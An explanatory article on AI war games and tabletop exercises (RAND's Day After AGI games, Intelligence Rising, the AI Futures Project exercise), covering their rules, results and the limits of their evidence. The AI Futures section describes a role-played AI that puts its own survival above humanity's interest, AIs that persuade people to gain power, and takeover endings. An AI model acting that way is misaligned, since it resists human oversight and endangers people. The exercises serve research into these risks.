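# War games and tabletop exercises on transformative AI, and the solutions their players choose

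## What a war game or tabletop exercise on AI is

A war game is an exercise in which people take roles in a conflict or contest, make decisions, and face the consequences of their own and others' choices. A tabletop exercise is similar, but consists mostly of players discussing, for a few hours, how to respond to a scenario that the organisers have prepared. Since 2017, researchers, think tanks and governments have used both to study transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as electricity did.

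RAND, an American research organisation, ran one such exercise four times in 2025. The players play the US president's senior security advisers. An expert tells them that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and that 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. The players have to advise the president even though the government does not know who carried out the attack.

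### The parts of an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise in enough detail to serve as a model of the form. The scenario takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that the world is otherwise unchanged. Ten to sixteen people take part. Each represents the interests of an assigned office but need not imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor runs the meeting.

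The game is played in turns, each covering a period of time in the scenario. In the first turn, the players hear the briefing, ask questions, and discuss their goals. They also discuss courses of action, which are prepared options (in this game, from their imaginary staffs) that they can accept, change or reject. The second turn is set a week later, when the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. In some runs, the players also discuss what the government could have done beforehand. Notetakers record the session, and the researchers use the notes to write an after-action report, which is an account of what the players discussed and decided. The game takes two hours, and the players don't need to prepare.

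Robot Insurgency has almost no adjudication, the step that settles whether a player's action succeeds. RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so nothing the players recommend in the first turn can prevent its events. In exercises that leave more open, somebody has to decide whether a sanction works or an attempt to steal secrets succeeds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods: the facilitator's own judgement, a matrix that weighs each action against the resources behind it, or a "white cell" of one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. A white cell helps when players might suspect the facilitator of steering the game.

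Exercises also differ in whether the players face opponents. According to the gaming blog that carries *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), the strategist Thomas Schelling thought a game needed at least two separate groups making decisions without knowing each other's plans, because only then do bluff, bargaining and misunderstanding arise. By this definition, Robot Insurgency is not a game, since a single committee responds to a script. When its players propose working with China, there is no one playing China who could refuse.

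### Long and short, free and rule-bound

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort exercises by size. A decision game lasts an hour or two. Players get a prompt, answer questions about it and explain their reasoning, and their choices usually don't affect the scenario. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play, but one facilitator can generally manage it. A full-scale war game runs for days, sometimes more than a week, and may take a year to plan. The MIT Wargaming Lab's Crisis 2030, described on the lab's *Flagship Games* page, is a modest example. Thirty people in four teams spent two days in 2025 playing governments and companies in an international crisis.

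Longer exercises allow more detail, but organisers don't always need it. RAND kept its AI exercises light so that it could repeat them with many different groups. They are called tabletop exercises but have the length and fixed plot of a decision game. The labels are used loosely, so it is more informative to know how many teams played, for how long, and who decided what happened next.

The other main design choice is how much the rules restrict the players. In free-form play, people announce what they do and the facilitator narrates the result. In rule-bound play, they have budgets, a limited number of moves, or a fixed list of technologies to pursue. Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, compared the two as teaching tools in an essay for an Australian defence website. Free-form play lets experienced people learn from what the others know, but no instructor can check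 everything they say, and players may leave convinced of something false. Rule-bound games are better for showing how a system works, but they cost far more to build, and players will misunderstand the system if the rules model it poorly.

### What organisers want from a game, and what they may conclude

In 2020 Bartels divided policy games into four types by purpose, a scheme that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise.

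In a *system exploration* game, experts play so that the organisers can see how they think the parts of a problem are connected. Robot Insurgency fits this type best. Its players wanted quite different responses depending on whether they blamed the attack on China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so Smith and colleagues concluded that the government needs to be able to trace such an attack quickly. This finding reflects how well-informed people see the problem, and they could be wrong.

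In an *alternative conditions* game, the organisers change something about the situation, such as whether a rival state is ahead or behind, and see whether players decide differently. Of the four types, this is the closest to an experiment. It can support a claim about cause and effect if there are enough runs under each condition to rule out chance and the quirks of particular groups. Robot Insurgency's four runs of nearly the same scenario with different players cannot support such a claim.

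In an *innovation* game, players look for options that nobody has yet proposed. A single run may produce a good idea, but it cannot show that the idea would work. The US Naval War College had a famous success with its games between the world wars, which influenced the tactics of the Pacific campaign. Bartels points out that the college's staff ran these games over many years, varying the set-up and doing research between rounds.

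An *evaluation* game measures players against a standard of good conduct. A fire drill can do this because everyone agrees on what people should do in a fire. People don't agree on how to handle the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work), so organisers who say a team handled it well are mostly saying that the team did what they themselves would have done.

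Another purpose is teaching, which was the main aim of Intelligence Rising, the longest-running of the AI exercises. A teaching game succeeds if the players leave understanding something new. Whether their choices are also evidence about the world is a separate question that depends on how much freedom they had and how much they already knew.

What a game produces also depends on how the organisers phrase their question. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels tells sponsors that a broad question tends to produce topics for further study, while a focused one tends to produce more specific hypotheses. Either way, testing happens after the game, using other methods.

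### Why a game is not a forecast

The RAND analyst William Schwabe wrote in 1994 that "the output of a game is not a forecast, solution, or rigorous validation," in a passage reproduced by the blog behind *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game*. Most people who run games for a living agree. Bartels wrote in War on the Rocks in 2017 that games cannot credibly predict even how well a new weapon will perform. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of war games, values them for showing how and why players reached an outcome.

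If players in nine runs out of ten put AI companies under state control, the result shows what those players did in that scenario, not that there is a 90 per cent chance of nationalisation, in which a state takes ownership or full control of a company. The organisers picked the scenario because it was interesting, and nobody knows how likely it is. They also picked the players, most of whom would not hold the offices they play in a real crisis. Where the facilitator adjudicates, the ending also partly reflects the facilitator's own opinion.

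Robert Levine, a critic of RAND's early crisis games, raised the further worry in the 1960s that playing through a plausible scenario makes it feel probable. Psychologists have since found, similarly, that people rate an event as more likely when they can picture it more easily. Levine also expected that if a result looked like a confirmed policy conclusion, readers would treat it as one. William Jones, who designed games at RAND, replied in 1964 that a game built from today's newspapers and tomorrow's equipment was an imperfect guide to the future, but that he knew of no better one. RAND's AI exercises are still built in roughly this way.

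Jones has a point, because a game with well-chosen players does carry some information about the future, though mainly about opinion. When the players are serving officials, their choices in the exercise are at least a clue to what they would choose in office. The exercise cannot settle whether those choices would work.

### From nuclear proliferation to AI

RAND was running political-military games in the early 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in these games, while its social scientists held back. The method behind RAND's AI exercises came four decades later. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted to know how Washington would think about the spread of nuclear weapons after the fall of the Soviet Union. They had groups of 6 to 12 people act as advisers to the president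 in three steps. On "the day of", a crisis built up. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The last step, "the day before", was set months or years earlier, and the group considered which policies might have prevented or softened the crisis. Each step ended with a memo to the president.

The 239 people who played at least one of the four scenarios included Air Force staff, congressional aides, defence consultants and journalists. The researchers explained why they had rejected other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews took too long. A questionnaire without a random sample would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. They also rejected a game with two opposing sides, because the runs might have diverged too much for them to compare the players' strategies. They therefore chose the "Day After"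 format, which has no opponent, and accepted less interaction so that the runs would be comparable. Millot and colleagues disclaimed any statistical relevance for their findings, but they did claim to have found the main schools of thought that would dominate the Washington debate in the near future.

RAND next used the method for intelligence studies and for what people then called information warfare. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995. In the scenario, set around the year 2000, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and the attacks reached computer networks inside the United States. Senior security officials played alongside executives from telecommunications and computer companies, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996).

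Role-play about AI strategy began in England in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried out an unstructured exercise. Avin and others kept revising it, and in 2019 it gained rules and became Intelligence Rising. For some years there were few other exercises like it. In autumn 2024 a forum post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, called for exercises with real decision-makers, and one commenter replied that there were already "at least two efforts".

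The number of runs then rose fast. Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that his team had completed 52 runs in a year, across nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He wrote that the goal was "not prediction but preparedness". The first after-action report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), appeared that month and covered a scenario called Two Moonshots. By April 2026, RAND had run another scenario, Viral Uplift, ten times with a total of 119 participants, as described in a further *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). According to RAND's page on its *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total number of runs is now in the hundreds.

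### Centralised and distributed responses

Players in these exercises propose a great many things, and to compare them it helps to sort the proposals by who would end up making the decisions. A centralised response puts decisions about AI in few hands. It comes in three kinds:

- *State control of companies.* A government directs what AI companies do. Nationalisation is the strong version. In a public-private partnership, the milder one, the company continues to exist but shares resources and control with the state under a formal arrangement.
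- *A single development project.* Work that several developers were doing separately moves into one programme, national or international.
- *A binding rule or pause for all.* The developers stay separate, but one decision binds every one of them, as with a licensing law, a moratorium, or a treaty between the United States and China to slow down.

These can overlap. A government that nationalises its leading companies and merges their laboratories has done the first two at once.

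A distributed response is one that many actors carry out separately. For example, power companies harden their networks and keep manual backups, and courts hold developers liable for damage. Competing firms offer alternatives to a product that has failed, and hospitals and small businesses get access to good defensive software. A rough test is whether the response still works if somebody refuses to take part. A hardened power grid in Ohio is still worth having if Texas does nothing, but a treaty to slow down may collapse if one major power stays out.

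Some proposals fall between centralised and distributed, such as those from the 1995 exercise, in which senior officials and executives played in the same "Day After" format that RAND now uses for AI. The players widely agreed that one office close to the president should lead the response to information warfare, coordinating government departments and working with industry. Nobody supported having the government "seize control" of the media or the Internet, and the players did not believe that shutting down infrastructure would be an effective defence. They liked the idea of federal incentives, including tax breaks, for private network owners to detect attacks and recover from them. On the scheme above, this is mostly a distributed response with a central coordinator.

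## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of a race between states and companies

Players in Intelligence Rising compete against each other, unlike those in RAND's "Day After" format. Teams play the United States, China and two AI companies. Over about a decade of scenario time, each team tries to develop the most advanced AI or to stop others from doing so first. Around 1,000 people have taken part over five years, according to *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance*, a funding appeal by Modeling Cooperation, which builds the game's software.

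*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes two years of free-form trials of the game at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people. Players often chose their own roles. In one Cambridge game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a mostly contented public with a universal basic income, and an AGI whose safety nobody could agree on. The outcomes of the free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's views, and the games differed so much that patterns were hard to find. Avin and colleagues therefore fixed the roles and wrote rules for AI research.

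### The rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the version played between 2020 and 2024. The slides used to brief the players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, add some details.

The game has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet or Microsoft for the United States and Tencent or Baidu for China. By 2025 a company team might play OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The designers tried other kinds of team early on, but teams that neither did advanced AI research nor governed it had little effect on the outcome.

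Each turn represents two years, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). A turn takes about half an hour to play, and a game has four to six turns. In each turn, the teams first negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator resolves all the moves together and narrates the result.

Each team gets two policy actions per turn. These can be almost anything, from passing a law to blockading an island, but at least one must be public. The limit forces teams to prioritize. A US government that uses both actions to try to win the next election does nothing about AI for two years.

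A team backs up its actions with four resources that the facilitator tracks as numbers: hard (military) power, soft power, cyber power and budget. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success, so a roll of three dice produces at least one success about 70 per cent of the time. The facilitator decides what a success or failure means for the story.

Each team also has some AI "talent", a number representing researchers, data and computing power together. Every turn, the team has to assign all of it, either to basic research, which opens up new technologies, or to products and capabilities that use available technologies. It can do either in secret. The technologies form a tree with two lanes, one for language and modelling the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Research brings benefits quickly. On the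 sample cards in the slides, a general language model adds a point of talent, a product that continues users' prompts adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power.

New applications also bring "concerns", which are harmful side effects that players can try to deal with. If they don't, global stability falls. It starts at 7 out of 10 and has typically dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

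The tree has four levels, and the fourth leads to two possible systems. The first is AGI, which in this game means a single AI agent that pursues goals. The second is "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of specialised systems that together can do the same work. The designers call both radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

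A team wins if it develops either system safely, or if one of its four resources stays at least three points above the next-highest team's for a full turn. Everybody loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone deploys either system without enough safety work. The slides list no joint victory, and the facilitators call the game implicitly zero-sum.

A dice roll determines whether a deployed system is safe. Safety research done beforehand improves the odds, though facilitators varied somewhat in how they judged this. If several teams deploy at once, each rolls separately and a single failure leads to a bad ending, so each additional team that deploys adds to the risk.

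Three further rules affect which solutions succeed:

- *US elections.* Every two turns, a dice roll decides who wins the presidency. The facilitator takes into account things like the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference. If the other party wins, the US team has to play a new president.
- *US nationalisation.* When the US team tries to nationalise a company, it faces an extra check. This can be a test of internal stability, which represents opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power against the company, which represents a legal challenge.
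- *Defection.* After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator can ask each of them in secret whether it will comply or cheat. The more effort the parties have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat. This rule is optional.

### A composite game

The game below combines patterns and sample moves that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report from different games, and no group played exactly this sequence.

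In the first turn, Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa to attract talent. The US government offers more visas to AI researchers and worries about disinformation and data privacy. The facilitator introduced China and Tencent as separate teams, but their players have moved to the same table and are planning together. China secretly begins a cyber operation to monitor Alphabet's research.

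By the second turn, AI products are making money and causing problems. Alphabet tells both governments that AI safety is important while putting most of its talent into building more powerful systems. The US team successfully uses both of its actions to help the president get re-elected.

In the third turn, the American companies set up a joint organisation for safety research. Alphabet also agrees to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, which slows Alphabet but doesn't stop it. The two governments contain the crisis, but global stability drops.

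In the fourth turn, China nationalises Tencent. The US team tries to take over Alphabet, fails its check, and settles for a public-private partnership in which Alphabet still decides when to deploy. Then the other party wins the presidential election, and the new president abandons their predecessor's understandings with China.

When the fifth turn begins, Alphabet is close to AGI. China has more cyber power and steals the research, so both sides can now build it. With minutes left, the teams draft a treaty to slow down. The facilitator asks each team privately whether it will comply, and one decides to cheat. The facilitator then asks Alphabet whether it wants to delay deployment because the system may not be safe. Alphabet and China both deploy and roll for safety. China's system passes, but Alphabet's fails, and everybody loses.

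Some games went better than this, and players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Nearly all the games ended with a dice roll, even when an agreement had held. The facilitators write that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to a dice roll. However, they built the roll into the game to represent their belief that nobody will be sure such a system is safe, so it is an assumption rather than a finding.

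### What the 43 games are evidence of

Gruetzemacher and colleagues posted their study in 2024 and published it in the journal *Futures* in 2025. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Five were played by 20 to 60 people at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people: seven for university courses, seven for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, six for student groups, six for non-academic training courses, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three listed as "other". The study has no category for governments.

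In at least 25 of the games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Another 14 games had at least a couple of such players. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, eight were fully remote, seven were in the United States, and the rest were in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore, with none in China. The players tended to be young, well-educated and affluent Europeans and North Americans who had heard about the game by word of mouth.

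The findings are based on the recollections of three facilitators: Shahar Avin, who ran or helped run 20 of the games, James Fox (19) and Ross Gruetzemacher (15). They were supposed to fill in a form after every game, describing what happened and rating how prominent eleven themes had been, such as agreements between states, espionage and military threats, but they did this for 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report for the client. For most of the rest, the evidence is probably just what the facilitators could remember, in some cases nearly four years later.

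Alexander Saeri, the one author who wasn't a facilitator, organised the recollections. He gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The three then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. Finally, they met to group their answers on a virtual whiteboard and agree on what mattered most.

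Answering separately first was sensible, since it stopped the most confident person from setting the agenda. But the three had been comparing notes for years, and they say their views aren't independent. They had also designed the game, decided what happened in it and written the paper. Perhaps the most frustrating weakness is that the paper gives few counts. Things happen "often", "in quite a few games" or in "a large minority", and readers can't tell whether a large minority means 10 games or 20. The forms could have supplied numbers for 17 games, but the paper doesn't report the ratings.

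The 43 games come closest to system exploration among Bartels's four types, because they show how three well-informed people came to see the race after watching many others play it.

### Cooperation from the top

Companies raced when left to themselves, and did so almost every time if their research was public. They also worked hard to convince governments that safety mattered, then cut corners on safety as the end of the game approached.

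Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish races by how far states are involved. Sometimes companies competed only with each other. In most games, states joined in by funding companies, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority, states competed directly, which usually required nationalisation because the companies were so far ahead in research. This part of the paper counts public-private partnerships as nationalisation, so some of these games may not have involved a government taking over a company.

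The facilitators found that cooperation was hard and usually came about only when a government stepped in, through a partnership or nationalisation. This makes sense because a company that slows down alone gets overtaken, while a government can slow all the companies in its territory at once. Joint organisations tended to appear in the middle of a game, and governments sought more control towards the end.

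In China, the government and the company behaved almost as one team throughout, so formal nationalisation changed little. In the United States, the government rarely took full control of the company. Usually the two formed a partnership in which the government provided military protection. This pooled a lot of resources but left the final say over deployment, the most important decision, with the company.

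Players almost never used the Defense Production Act, which the paper describes as effectively letting federal agencies take control of companies critical to national security. The facilitators think this was because the companies had already become too powerful. Their cash reserves and research capacity could match or exceed what the government had available for AI.

The finding that nationalisation is harder in the United States mostly reflects the facilitators' own assumption. They made American takeovers pass an extra check because they expected, reasonably, that Congress and the courts would resist. It is more informative that American teams often tried anyway, and that the China and Tencent players sat down together without being told to, though even that may reflect how people in Britain and America imagine China. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable in Western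 roles, and they doubted that feeling confident in a role meant playing it accurately.

The same caution applies to the finding that China acted more predictably and took safety at least as seriously as the United States. In the game, the US team could lose an election every other turn, while China has no elections. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements and ended badly, though how badly depended on how players portrayed the new president. They add that even American players had trouble switching parties. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that the race was "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and he thought the new administration was already showing this.

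Government players also struggled to come up with inventive regulation, and mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while the companies were automating large numbers of jobs or closing in on AGI. Strong early action on safety sometimes faded as governments turned to other goals. Players rarely prioritized auditing the companies, even though secret research was one of the main ways companies broke their promises.

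This weakens the case for nationalisation. If hardly anyone tried serious auditing, the games can't show whether a government could have got the same cooperation through auditing instead of a takeover. A player with half an hour and two actions may choose a takeover because it covers everything in one short sentence, while a good licensing system takes months to design.

### Agreements and pauses

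Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, at least one team usually defected, typically one with a lot of research capacity. More often, the teams began serious negotiations near the end, when one side was about to win, and ran out of time before they found terms that both governments could accept. Treaties drafted in a hurry often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes.

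The defection check may have encouraged cheating. When a facilitator takes players aside and asks whether they'd like to cheat, the option becomes obvious, and they can choose it without organising a secret laboratory or persuading colleagues to go along. Real governments, though, don't need a facilitator to give them the idea. The check also rewards players who prepare, because cheating gets harder as they invest in verification. This fits the facilitators' advice to recognise the problem early, build trust over years and then sign a treaty with rigorous verification. Similarly, Avin and colleagues found in the earlier trials that agreements came more easily when cooperation started early, or when everyone recognised a common threat such as a dangerous technology nearing completion.

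The facilitators came to think that a treaty also needs to settle what happens to the loser. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, even when the leader had done a lot of safety work. A government that expects its rival to control the future has little reason to care how carefully the rival's AI was built. So each side would have to promise that the other's political system could survive, whoever won the race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that they don't know how to hold a state to that promise once it has the most powerful technology in the world. They think the two countries would have to build safeguards into the AI systems themselves and inspect each other's work, which would require unprecedented cooperation on their most sensitive national security technology. They also say that they have grown more accepting of China winning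 the race, provided that Western states keep their autonomy, because they consider this far better than a catastrophe.

Games often ended better when players paused before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, since the pause gave them time to verify that their systems were safe. The facilitators suspect that such caution is less realistic than what players usually did. The pause also may not have caused the better endings, because teams that manage to agree on one are probably already getting along better than most and might have had a good ending anyway. And since safety research improves the final roll, the rules more or less guarantee that a pause helps if teams use it for that research.

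In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was ready to deploy the option of a delay, but no team chose to delay because of imminent safety concerns. This finding is the hardest to attribute to faulty memory, because a single exception would have stood out. It's also striking because many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to, and in almost every game at least one team had championed safety.

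Still, the rules strongly encourage this gamble. The offer comes at the end of a session of about four hours, when deploying safely wins the game and waiting may let a rival deploy instead. Players don't have to live with the result, while a chief executive with a dangerous system would have far more to lose and could wait longer than one turn. The finding is good evidence that caring about safety doesn't stop people from gambling when they think the race is nearly over, but much weaker evidence about what a real company would do.

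### The case for nationalisation with a treaty

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation, especially together with international agreements, solved the coordination problem most effectively and gave players the best chance of winning. The reasoning is that nationalisation stops the companies in each country from racing each other or deceiving their own government. A treaty then has to deal only with the race between the two states, and fewer independent parties might break it.

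They recommend that governments look into nationalisation early, because it would be better to prepare the option now, with ample safeguards, than to improvise it in an emergency. The United States might need new legislation or the Defense Production Act, they write. They also want the preparations to address the companies' concerns.

The evidence for the combination comes from what the paper calls a "small number of games", and in some of those, deception broke the agreement and the game ended in conflict. As with pauses, the players in these games were unusually good at cooperating, so nobody can separate the effect of the policy from the effect of having those players.

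Nationalisation can also alarm the other state, because it joins a company's resources to a government's. In one of the sample moves, China nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power. The facilitators report that large gaps in military or cyber power between the US and China were destabilising and made a safe deployment less likely. So a takeover that ends the race between a country's own companies can make the race between the two countries more dangerous, and without a treaty it may do more harm than good. Leaving everything to the companies wasn't safe either, because when both governments stayed mostly out of it, American companies tended to lead and to neglect safety, and China sometimes responded with force.

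The paper gives its other suggestions less attention, and several of them are less centralised. The theft of trained models or research secrets was among the most common events in the game, and it often ruined plans that had been going well for hours. Every company could guard against this by improving its own security, without a treaty or a change of ownership. The facilitators also want governments to require more transparency from companies and to employ technical staff who can assess developments for themselves. At the other extreme, they mention an international project to develop safe AI, modelled on the Large Hadron Collider or the International Space Station. They don't raise the idea of a single project for the whole world anywhere else, and they don't say that any group of players tried it.

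The choice of actors limits what these games can show about control. The facilitators acknowledge that the game concentrates on very large companies and leaves out much of what start-ups do. They also found it hard to represent firms such as Mistral and Meta, which were releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A government that takes over the one big company in its country looks much more in control if nobody else has a capable model. Avin and colleagues had raised a related worry in 2019, that the game is always about powerful people and never about the people their decisions affect.

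The designers also chose to make AI advance faster than they expected, partly to make the game exciting and partly so that the political situation would still be familiar when the most advanced systems arrived. By 2024 they thought the faster timeline had turned out to be surprisingly accurate. It leaves less time for responses that take many years, such as building up case law on liability. That is a fair result if fast progress is realistic, but it comes from the timeline rather than from anything the players worked out.

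### After the 43 games

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to reflect new research on governing advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out every game that used it, and no results from those games appear to have been published since. That's a pity, because the weakest part of the earlier evidence is that government players in the 43 games had to invent their policies on the spot and weren't very good at it. If players with a set of policies to work from still turn to nationalisation, the preference looks more solid, but if they choose audits or licensing, the earlier result had a lot to do with a lack of ideas. Comparing the two versions would be close to what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game, although the players and the state of real AI have changed as well.

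Modeling Cooperation built a web application for the game that automates part of the facilitator's work and makes it easier to train new facilitators. It plans to support creating new teams during play and to improve how policies affect the state of the game. More facilitators should help with one of the study's problems, which is that its conclusions rest on three people who designed the game together. More automation might also make it easier to record what happens in every game.

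The facilitators had the impression that players could change their beliefs a great deal in one session. Players came to see very large changes from AI as possible, grew less sure of their own forecasts, and paid more attention to cybersecurity and computing power. But these impressions come from conversations during and just after play, with people who may have wanted to be polite.

The 2024 version of the paper by Gruetzemacher and colleagues referred to a forthcoming study of the players by Lara Mani, who had helped develop the online version of the game, and others. The journal version no longer names her, and says only that a separate project is using surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence more rigorously. CSER also describes surveys before and after play and promises a series of academic publications. The study by Mani and colleagues does not seem to have been published,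 so whether the game has a lasting effect on players' views is still unknown.

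## The AI Futures Project exercise: playing out the arrival of superintelligence

Intelligence Rising usually ends once someone deploys a system as capable as AGI. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, runs an exercise that starts when AGI is nearly finished and covers much less time. One player acts as the AI. The team uses the exercise partly to inform its own forecasts. The project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI.

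### A forecast and a game that shaped each other

The exercise takes its opening from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at every task by the end of 2027. The project meant it as a forecast. Its team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. The published version has two endings, one in which the leading American company keeps racing and one in which it slows down. The team wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome as well.

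They say they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives a less precise figure of "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants, and puts the total number of runs at over 30.

So the games shaped the forecast, which now sets their starting point and pace. Players who leave thinking that AI 2027 is plausible do so partly because they have just spent an afternoon playing under its assumptions. The scenario and the games therefore aren't independent evidence.

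### How the game is played

The exercise is designed for 8 to 14 people and takes four hours, though one player remembers a session of more than six. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The roles include the White House, the Chinese government, AI companies, Europe, the AI safety community and the AI. *AGI Animals Wargame* (2025) describes a version that campaigners adapted for animal advocates.

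In the standard version, play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best human programmers. China has stolen the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the system, so it can run its own copy. Both countries are using the AI to speed up their AI research.

The organisers start here because it's the last point in their scenario that they consider anywhere near a robust prediction. They doubt that governments will intervene in a major way before AI can do a research engineer's job, but expect them to consider extreme moves afterwards. This is a sensible place to begin a four-hour game about superintelligence, but it means that slower work, such as securing the company's computers against the theft, has already failed before any player makes a decision.

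Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one run and wrote about it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025). A dozen people took part. Two played the president and the White House chief of staff, while one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided the game. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training its successors. The players pursued their characters' goals, drawing on what they knew about AI or national security from their careers, and hoped to reach a peaceful ending.

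Adler began by rolling dice to decide what the AI valued. The organisers leave this to chance because they believe nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as its developers want. Adler's AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Other rolls can produce an AI that shares human goals, or one with a mixture of good and bad goals.

This exercise uses dice to set the AI's values at the start, whereas Intelligence Rising rolls for safety at the end. The human players have to choose how far to trust the AI as the game goes on, which gives them more to do but also makes the result depend on how well one person plays the AI. Adler, who played the AI, expected a real superintelligence to come up with better plans, so a human victory in this game is weaker evidence than it looks. The game may also overstate the AI's abilities, since the AIs in these games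 are very good at persuading people and at least one player doubts that real ones will be as good.

The facilitator has a hard job, because a dozen people may each try something inventive in the same half-hour. One player wished for a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies instead of depending on quick rulings by an overstretched facilitator.

Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project, governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not others. The project hasn't published a count of these outcomes, so outsiders can't work out how often a given response succeeded.

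### A cautious America and a cautious China

One player has taken part in two variants that show how much depends on which government wants to slow down.

The first resembled the policy proposal that the project later named "Plan A". The US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

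In the other variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life. China couldn't get a deal, and the AIs won easily.

The difference comes from what each side can expect without an agreement. The United States has most of the computing power, so it would probably win the race and China would probably lose, with both facing the same risk of an AI takeover. China therefore has reason to accept almost any terms for a US-proposed pause that give it a share of the future, but when China proposes a pause, it is asking the United States to give up a probable victory and has very little to offer in return.

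In the AI Futures Project's 2027 scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. In the game, China could be ahead on safety and devote all its resources to catching up on computing power, and still be in a weak position. It couldn't win support from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

China also had very little time, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence, or perhaps three or four rounds. Kokotajlo thinks China could have been bolder and pushed harder for a deal early on, and he would like to play the variant again to see whether China can win.

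Force didn't solve the problem either. At one point, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's stock of AI chips. This made Taiwan more important, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the remaining stock. Attacking a rival's data centres to slow the race may therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan's chip factories.

The bargaining argument is persuasive, but it leaves out what the Americans believe, which matters at least as much as computing power. Racing is a good alternative to a deal only if they think they will control what they build. If they thought the AI would probably turn on them, winning the race would be worth very little, and China's offer would look attractive. In the Plan A game, the country with the most power was also the one that took the danger seriously, but in Optimal China these were different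 countries. A useful third variant would have both governments worried but neither especially competent, which may be closer to a real crisis than either game so far.

Two games are also very little evidence. Bartels would call this an alternative conditions design, but with one run under each condition, the players' skill or the AI's goals could explain the difference. The AI in Optimal China had a very strong drive for power, though it had some ethical limits. With a luckier draw, the humans might have survived without any treaty.

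The Plan A game counted as a win for the humans because they managed to pause. Even a full session of eight rounds, at a few months each, covers only about two years, so the game can't show whether a pause would last through several elections, a recession or a quarrel over Taiwan. In Intelligence Rising, a change of president often ended such agreements.

### Why so many games end with one person in control

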